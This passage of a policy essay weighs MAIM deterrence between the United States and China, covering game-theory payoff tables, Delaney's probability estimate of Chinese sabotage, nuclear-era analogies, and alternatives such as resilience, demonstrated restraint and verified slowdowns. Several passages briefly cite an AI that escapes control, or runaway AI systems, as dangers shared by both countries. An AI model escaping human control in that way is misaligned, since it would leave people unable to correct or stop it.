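Hendrycks and Khoja can answer the objection that nobody would believe the threats by saying that mild early attacks would show resolve. Delaney explains that China in particular might need to make such attacks because it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. American officials might therefore take a new warning for a bluff unless China began to act on it.

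The argument is strongest for actions that require the attacker to risk or give up something. One more routine intrusion is weak evidence of what a government would risk in a crisis. Openly damaging a data centre would be much stronger evidence, because the attacker would have exposed itself to retaliation. But the public damage would also give the victim more reason to retaliate.

The United States tried something close to an escalation ladder in Vietnam. From 1965 it bombed North Vietnam in gradually increasing steps, with pauses during which Hanoi could offer to negotiate. Wallace Thies, in *When Governments Collide* (1980), found that the signals often went wrong because military operations contradicted the diplomatic messages and Washington poorly understood how leaders in Hanoi saw the war. The gradual pace also gave North Vietnam time, which it used to disperse its fuel supplies and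 build air defences. The campaign ended in 1968 without forcing Hanoi to give up the war in the South.

North Vietnam was fighting for national unification, which it valued more than anything the bombing destroyed. A government that regarded superintelligence as the key to permanent security might value it as highly. One that wanted it mainly for prestige or economic growth would be easier to persuade, and early pressure might then work as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. A government might also be more willing to back down because it can do so quietly. Delaney suggests American leaders could say they were slowing AI development out of concern for safety, without mentioning China.

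Delaney also expects a China worried enough to attack to be willing to limit its own AI in exchange. This would strongly affect the American response, because a demand that both countries slow down looks like a settlement. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, Washington would see an attempt to win the race, and he thinks it would probably escalate.

### The hair-trigger objection

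A threat too weak to deter a rival can still be dangerous. The RAND critics warn of a "hair-trigger balance" and do not think MAIM would reproduce Cold War stability. Mazarr argues that it inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM the AI projects are supposed to remain vulnerable, so there is something to gain.

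*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), uses game theory to explore this incentive. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does. These invented numbers show how that can happen, with the American result first in each pair and higher numbers better:

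| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

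Root then adds complications, including "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the competition less stable. Repetition does not help, which is surprising because players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a cheat in later rounds. That threat is less useful if one country may gain so large a lead that later rounds no longer matter.

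Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control. In the table, suppose that a country which sabotages its rival and races on alone now gets 2.5 instead of 4, because it might lose control of what it builds. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that also holds back, since 3 is more than 2.5. It is still a bad reply to a rival that sabotages. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better if:

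3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

Restraint is the better choice for a government only when p, the probability it assigns to its rival also holding back, is greater than two-thirds. Two governments that both understood the danger could therefore still attack each other if neither was that confident. A rumour that lowered a government's estimate from 70 to 60 per cent would be enough to make attacking the better choice, which is roughly what the RAND critics mean by a hair trigger.

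Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such pressures would exist without MAIM. Root's model gives this some support, because the incentive to sabotage appears in it without any published ladder. They would add that talks and inspections could raise p. But MAIM makes the problem worse by asking states to leave their projects exposed, which preserves the reward for striking first. The hoped-for increase in trust would have to outweigh this effect.

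Faster decisions would leave less time to correct a mistake. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare. Their precedent for handing such decisions to machines is the Soviet "dead hand" system, which could have launched nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. A state that feared losing its leaders or command networks in an AI conflict might be tempted to build something similar.

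### When states choose preventive attack

How frightened would a government have to be? Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework for answering this. They consider four things:

- how large and fast the expected shift in the balance of power is, and whether it can be reversed;
- how well a preventive attack, or some other preventive measure, would work;
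- what each of these would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway.

A government is most likely to attack if it expects a large and lasting shift in power, can prevent it without heavy losses, and believes its rival will attack or dominate it later. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This fits what is known about these conditions. Chinese experts mostly expect gradual change, sabotage seems likely to gain only months, and a missile attack on a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities.

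Circumstances could change quickly, because all four conditions depend partly on beliefs. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the paper's warning that leaders who expected to be left at their enemies' mercy "might roll the iron dice". He takes the framework to mean that much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform the world. He sees an awkward choice for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack.

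Burdette and Demelash also find, and repeat in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This suggests that the leader may be the greater danger, although most writers on MAIM imagine a country that is behind, usually China, attacking the country in front. One plausible explanation is that a country with AGI knows what it can do, whereas a country without it has to act on a forecast. The leader may also have better weapons and defences, so it would lose less by attacking. If the finding is right, a ladder that only describes how to stop a rival's bid for dominance leaves out the more likely war, in which a country that already has AGI attacks to keep others from catching up.

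Games also give some support to the more familiar fear. The developers of a board game about the AI race, in which teams play governments and companies, found that governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI. The developers said this concern had been growing over time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AGI crisis. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Burdette and Demelash's framework would predict this, but it is much easier for participants in an exercise to argue for aggression than for real leaders to order it.

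### Why the United States left China's bomb alone

The United States faced a comparable decision in the early 1960s, when its officials expected China to build a nuclear bomb and thought it might then become far more aggressive. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

The options covered much of a modern ladder, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan, airstrikes and joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

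In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought an attack would put them out of operation for perhaps four or five years at best, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed. They would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they wanted to reconsider striking the nuclear sites if the two countries were at war for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

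The case is good evidence that a great power can feel threatened by a rival's programme, have the means to attack it and still decide not to. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1964, so an American attack would have carried less risk than an attack by either country on the other would today. American intelligence was also incomplete. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on plutonium production could have missed the material used in the bomb.

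An important difference is that Robert Johnson judged a Chinese bomb to be tolerable. An official who expected superintelligence to let a rival disarm the United States would not judge the rival's AI programme tolerable, and could accept all of Johnson's reasoning about the drawbacks of an attack and still recommend one. The advisers' interest in striking if war broke out for another reason is also relevant to AI. Delaney says attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

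Five years later the Soviet Union came closer to carrying out such a threat. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, Moscow hinted that it might bomb China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) describes how the threat helped bring China to the negotiating table. The threat also led Beijing to evacuate its leaders from the capital and put its small nuclear force on alert. Both supporters of MAIM and its critics can therefore cite the episode, the former for the negotiations and the latter for the alert. Although the threat worked in the border dispute, it did not make China give up its nuclear weapons.

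### Delaney's estimate

Delaney combines many of these considerations in his estimate of a one-in-four chance that Chinese pressure will hold back American AI. He multiplies three probabilities. In 70 of 100 possible futures, China comes to expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. In 60 per cent of those 70, or 42, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. The United States backs down in 60 per cent of those 42, or about 25.

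In symbols, where A, B and C are the three events and the bar means "given that":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

Delaney calls the three claims "largely independent", but the multiplication is valid even if they are closely connected, because each probability already assumes that the earlier events have happened. Independence would matter if he had estimated the chance of an attack without first assuming that China was afraid.

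When one of the numbers changes, the others may change with it. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The first row below gives his figures, and the other rows are illustrative. The last column gives the chance that China delays American AI by at least six months and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome with the greatest danger of a wider war.

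| Assumption | A, B and C | US backs down | US is attacked but carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's own figures | 70%, 60%, 60% | 25% | 17% |
| Each figure 10 points higher | 80%, 70%, 70% | 39% | 17% |
| Each figure 10 points lower | 60%, 50%, 50% | 15% | 15% |
| China doubts that superintelligence is near | 40%, 60%, 60% | 14% | 10% |
| The US promises severe retaliation | 70%, 40%, 30% | 8% | 20% |
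| War over Taiwan has already begun | 70%, 80%, 40% | 22% | 34% |

Moving all three guesses down or up by ten points, which is well within reasonable disagreement, gives a result of 15 or 39 per cent. With A still at 70 per cent, B and C would both have to be about 85 per cent for the estimate to reach 50 per cent.

The retaliation row shows why a promise to hit back is hard to judge. In this example, the promise reduces effective attacks from 42 futures in 100 to 28. But a larger share of the remaining attacks lead to a confrontation, because the United States has committed to not giving in. With slightly different numbers, the promise would reduce both attacks and confrontations, so its value depends on how many attacks it prevents. If a war over Taiwan has already begun, attacks on data centres seem more likely, American concessions seem less likely, and the chance of a confrontation doubles.

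Delaney gives 25 per cent as the chance of slowing AI development by at least six months, but on his own definitions that chance is higher. An attack counts under B only if it causes a six-month delay, so the delay occurs in all 42 futures, including the 17 in which the United States carries on. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also gives way. The calculation also leaves out attacks that fail to cause a long delay, although a failed missile strike could start a war as easily as a successful one.

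The calculation also leaves out successful deterrence. If American leaders expected an attack and decided not to race, China would have no reason to attack, and the calculation would count this as a failure at B. Delaney recognises that the United States might respond this way, at least by not racing visibly, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. There are 28 futures in which China is afraid but does not attack effectively. If the United States had held back out of fear in a quarter of them, the chance that Chinese pressure restrains American AI would rise from 25 to 32 per cent.

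## Choosing a policy that does not depend on attack

Both countries in Root's game would be better off if neither attacked, but each has reason to attack unless it trusts the other. Several writers have looked for ways to weaken that incentive without threatening more sabotage.

Their proposals change different parts of an attacker's calculation. In the earlier model, an attack is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival's project is dangerous exceeds C / (qB), where C is the cost of attacking, q is the chance of success and B is the loss averted. The numbers below are again invented, and the first row repeats the original example.

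| What the target does | q | C | B | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 40% |
| Disperses its data centres | 0.25 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Promises heavy retaliation | 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 80% |
| Reassures the attacker about its aims | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 80% |
| Disperses and promises retaliation, but in a way that frightens the attacker | 0.25 | 40 | 400 | 40% |

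In the last row, dispersal and the promise of retaliation would have ruled out an attack if B had stayed at 100, but a fourfold increase in fear cancels their effect. A verified agreement would give the attacker better evidence about whether the project is dangerous, without changing these numbers.

### Surviving an attack

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which reverses the central threat of MAIM. They could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on foreign AI, which he expects to become more important than intelligence on foreign armed forces. It would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

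Mazarr considers resilience the most important part of the policy. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruption. An attacker could then neither cripple American AI nor escape retaliation. These preparations would also help against terrorists and runaway AI systems, which a threat to sabotage China does nothing to stop. He expects the path to superintelligence to bring many separate dangers of this kind, and thinks they are a bigger problem than a sudden shift in power.

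Some parts of this plan may undermine others. If both countries hide their data centres, each will find it harder to gather the intelligence that is supposed to reassure it. American investment to avoid falling behind could also look to Beijing like an attempt to get further ahead. Mazarr acknowledges that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. The plan depends most on his belief that AI will advance gradually, because a country that never falls far behind has less need to trust its rival.

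In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose a strategy for surviving the transition to advanced AI. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before deciding how to respond. Their main worry is an all-out race in which each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. They do not propose to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy depends less on promises than Mazarr's does, because the countermeasures would limit the damage if a rival did make a breakthrough.

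*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review, describes what this would involve, including a new agency to speed up countermeasures and a national intelligence centre for AI. It disputes the claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap. Spare data centres cost money, and the engineers who build them could be doing other work. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's long-run benefit from AI is what it gains minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country that copes best with failures may benefit most. That is a reason to think the money would be well spent. Jackson is writing about accidents, but the argument also applies to attacks, because a backup data centre is useful whatever destroyed the original.

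The same review raises a more serious objection, that an AI able to improve itself might advance faster than anyone could respond. If self-improvement made a rival's progress ten times faster, a countermeasure that took two years to build would arrive after the rival had made 20 years of progress at its earlier pace. Riding out the transition might then only postpone defeat. The review also finds it inconsistent to doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on them to spot dangerous new uses of AI. This second objection can be answered for most weapons, but not for cyberweapons. A rival has to build and test a new missile, for example, where satellites may see it.

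### Hardening and threatening retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive course without recommending it. The United States would harden its AI infrastructure, commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, and make its progress hard to follow. It would keep the chance of a decisive victory, which it would have to give up under MAIM. They call this course risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and an agreed ladder.

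A threat of massive retaliation is hard to believe when the provocation is small. In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, suggested that the United States might answer even limited communist aggression with its nuclear forces. Critics doubted that it would risk its own cities over a minor conflict, and that doubt helped produce Flexible Response. A threat to devastate China over a ruined training run would be hard to believe for the same reason, and a saboteur who expected to escape blame would have even less to fear. The threat would therefore work best against missile strikes, which China is already unlikely to attempt.

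Secrecy makes matters worse, because a rival that cannot see what the United States is building has to guess. The American refusal to give up a decisive victory would encourage it to guess the worst. The last row of the table describes this situation. Mazarr also proposes hiding data centres, but he at least tries to reduce the fear this causes.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

Perhaps the leading country could keep its advantage and convince others that it would never use that advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They claim only that this policy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best.

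They see two main obstacles. First, a promise made today has to hold after AI has made the United States far more powerful, when penalties that now seem large may have become trivial. Second, a new president may not share the old one's restraint, and even the same president may think differently once domination is possible.

A game in the paper's appendix shows why good intentions are hard to demonstrate. The United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but China does not. The United States can send a costly signal of restraint, and China then decides whether to attack. If China holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

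Suppose a war would cost each country 20 and an aggressive United States would gain 1,000 from domination. If the signal is simply money spent, a restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 1,020 to avoid the war and gain the 1,000. China therefore learns nothing from seeing the money spent.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise can work, because a restrained country never incurs it. But to restrain an aggressive country, the penalty must be at least as large as the prize, which is 1,000 in this example. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to.

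The prospects improve if China is uncertain, as it would be in practice. If domination would cost China 100 and war would cost it 20, China should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of being dominated is below 20 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use it to dominate China. The chance of domination is then 24 per cent, so China would attack. If American promises lowered the last figure to 50 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to 15 per cent and China would hold back.

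Partial reassurance might therefore be enough, as Patell and Guest argue. But if China's loss from domination were 1,000 instead of 100, it would tolerate only a 2 per cent chance of domination. The United States would then have to do far more than make speeches, because it would need to lower China's last figure from 80 to below 7 per cent.

Some of the proposed measures are fairly ordinary. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. Even these could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, for example, China might conclude that such weapons were close.

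Their more speculative ideas would impose larger penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, with an agreement that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons able to fire only in response to aggression. China would have to be sure that nobody could fool those weapons, and that the United States had no large stock of ordinary ones. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

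### Agreeing to slow down

A verified agreement would limit the technology itself, so governments would have less need to guess how a rival might use it. But the drawbacks are large. A halt would mean giving up useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and the United States would lose much of its lead.

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a slower alternative to a halt, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can check what those companies are doing. The summary *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the plan's estimate that about 99 per cent of relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.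 The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks would add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Researchers disagree about how far verification can go. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that inspectors could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would use purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted to process secret information without revealing it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are less hopeful in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will be harmful.

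These views are compatible because it is easier to check how a data centre uses its chips than to judge how dangerous a model is. They suggest that an agreement should limit computing power, at least at first, even though governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

Another risk of a slowdown is that countries keep building data centres while it lasts. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the deal then collapsed, all that computing power would make the race much faster than if there had been no deal. This matters little to someone who thinks the present race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion, since the deal could remove the shortage.

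Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the computing power that the other had added since the deal. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two might build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying a data centre there should kill no one and be less likely to start a war than bombing one in Texas.

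The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how governments would watch and threaten each other but gives them no procedure for making decisions. If inspectors found an experiment that China considered safe and the United States did not, the two governments would have no agreed way to settle the matter. They could destroy each other's computers, but that would be a poor way to resolve a disagreement about one experiment.

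### Exposed or protected data centres

MAIM's supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". Mazarr thinks vulnerability tempts a country to attack. American and Soviet leaders had a similar argument about missile defence.

At a summit in New Jersey in 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. He said that if the Soviet Union built them, the United States would have to build more missiles to get through. Kosygin found this perverse because defences, unlike missiles, save lives. The Soviet Union later accepted the American position. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide defences and limited each country to two protected areas,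 which a 1974 protocol cut to one. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States briefly defended a field of missile silos in North Dakota.

Strategists distinguished between defending missile silos and defending cities, because the same interceptor can make war less or more likely depending on which it protects. Defending silos helps a country's missiles survive an attack, so its enemy has less to gain from striking first. Defending all of a country's cities may let that country strike first and then block the missiles its enemy has left.

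Hendrycks and Khoja see a fortified superintelligence project as similar to the nationwide shield, because it would stop rivals from preventing a bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks protected AI infrastructure is more like the silos, because it leaves an attacker with little to gain. Each view is right about one kind of data centre. A data centre that houses an intelligence recursion could give its owner a decisive advantage, while one that runs missile warning or the banking system mainly helps the country keep functioning, but a single data centre can do both kinds of work.

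The later history of missile defence slightly supports Mazarr's view. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and expanded its defences. Russia did not attack, but it developed new nuclear weapons, which President Vladimir Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to the American withdrawal. This suggests that a rival is more likely to respond to protection by competing than by going to war. But American defences could never have stopped a large Russian attack, so Russia did not face the kind of loss that MAIM's supporters have in mind.

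Their best argument concerns the period of construction. Suppose, using the original numbers, that China thinks an American project has a 45 per cent chance of being dangerous. Attacking now brings an expected benefit of 0.45 × 0.5 × 100, or 22.5, and a loss of 20, for a net gain of 2.5. If China could instead wait a year, learn the truth and attack only a dangerous project, it would gain 30 in 45 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 13.5, so it should wait.

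Now suppose that the United States is moving the project underground, and that in a year an attack would have only a 10 per cent chance of working. The expected benefit of attacking would then be 10, less than the 20 China would lose by attacking, so China would not attack. Waiting is therefore worth nothing to China, while attacking now is worth 2.5. China should attack now, and the new defences would have caused an attack they were meant to prevent.

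This danger is much smaller if construction starts early, before rivals become alarmed. If China thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that the project was dangerous, it would lose far more than it gained by attacking, whatever protection the United States was building. Construction is most provocative in a crisis, when a government is most likely to want protection.

Some of the disagreement could be settled by compromise, as it was in 1972. A country can follow MAIM's advice to build far from cities and still disperse its data centres by spreading them across many remote places. Governments might also agree to protect military warning systems and essential services while leaving the largest training sites exposed. They would have to keep the two kinds of work in separate buildings, which would be expensive and need inspection.

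### Whether agreements need a threat behind them

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these alternatives still depend on deterrence. In their view, wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way "to detect and deny violations", and states will not hurry to build verification systems unless they are under pressure to do so. Threats of sabotage would create that pressure and enforce the halt.

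The ABM Treaty is a useful test because the Soviet Union broke it. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States declared a violation and later refused to conclude new arms agreements until the radar was gone, but it did not threaten to bomb the site. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted the breach.

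The treaty therefore survived a serious violation without a threat of attack, but the dispute took six years to resolve. The delay was tolerable because one unfinished radar could not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. A country that broke an AI agreement by starting a recursion might gain one within months, and refusing to sign further treaties would not be an adequate response. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case here, because an agreement on AI needs some penalty that takes effect quickly.

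The penalty need not be an attack. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. The sanctions did not restore the deal's limits, and five months later Iran was at war. The procedure also could not penalise the United States for abandoning the deal in 2018.

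Destroying computing power would be faster than sanctions and would directly stop the violation. Under Plan A, the victim would also have consented in advance, unlike the victim of a MAIM attack. But the threat might be unequal: if the United States had added five times as much computing power as China, it would lose five times as much in an exchange, and China might be more willing to start one. Each country would also have to trust that no hacker or panicking official would trigger the switch.

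The proponents' reply is partly right. A fast-moving violation needs fast enforcement, which a promise alone does not provide. But that does not mean states should start by threatening to sabotage one another, before they have agreed what counts as a violation. Fear of an accident could also push them to negotiate.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, when President Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, the two countries set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the channel is supposed to resemble the nuclear hotline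 and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, makes them sound more ambitious than they are. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese announcement still used "AI". The talks are an exchange of views and commit neither country to limiting its own AI or leaving the other's alone.

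The channel could still prevent some mistakes. If a Chinese training run failed for no obvious reason, Beijing could ask Washington about it before assuming sabotage. Supporters of MAIM want such contacts to explain their red lines, and supporters of Resilient Equilibrium want them to calm fears. However, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

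Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This might reduce the danger of automated retaliation, but it would not stop a human from ordering sabotage. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

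Conditions for arms control in general are poor. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The two countries had half a century of experience in counting warheads and still could not keep a treaty in force, so a first agreement on AI may take a long time.

A government can prepare for an agreement without yet deciding to sign it. In September, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) described a RAND proposal for the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how the technology will develop. The proposal includes paying now to learn more about who has how much computing power, and for technology to verify possible agreements. If the Oxford report is right that such technology would take a few years of serious effort, a government that waited for a crisis before starting would not have it in time.
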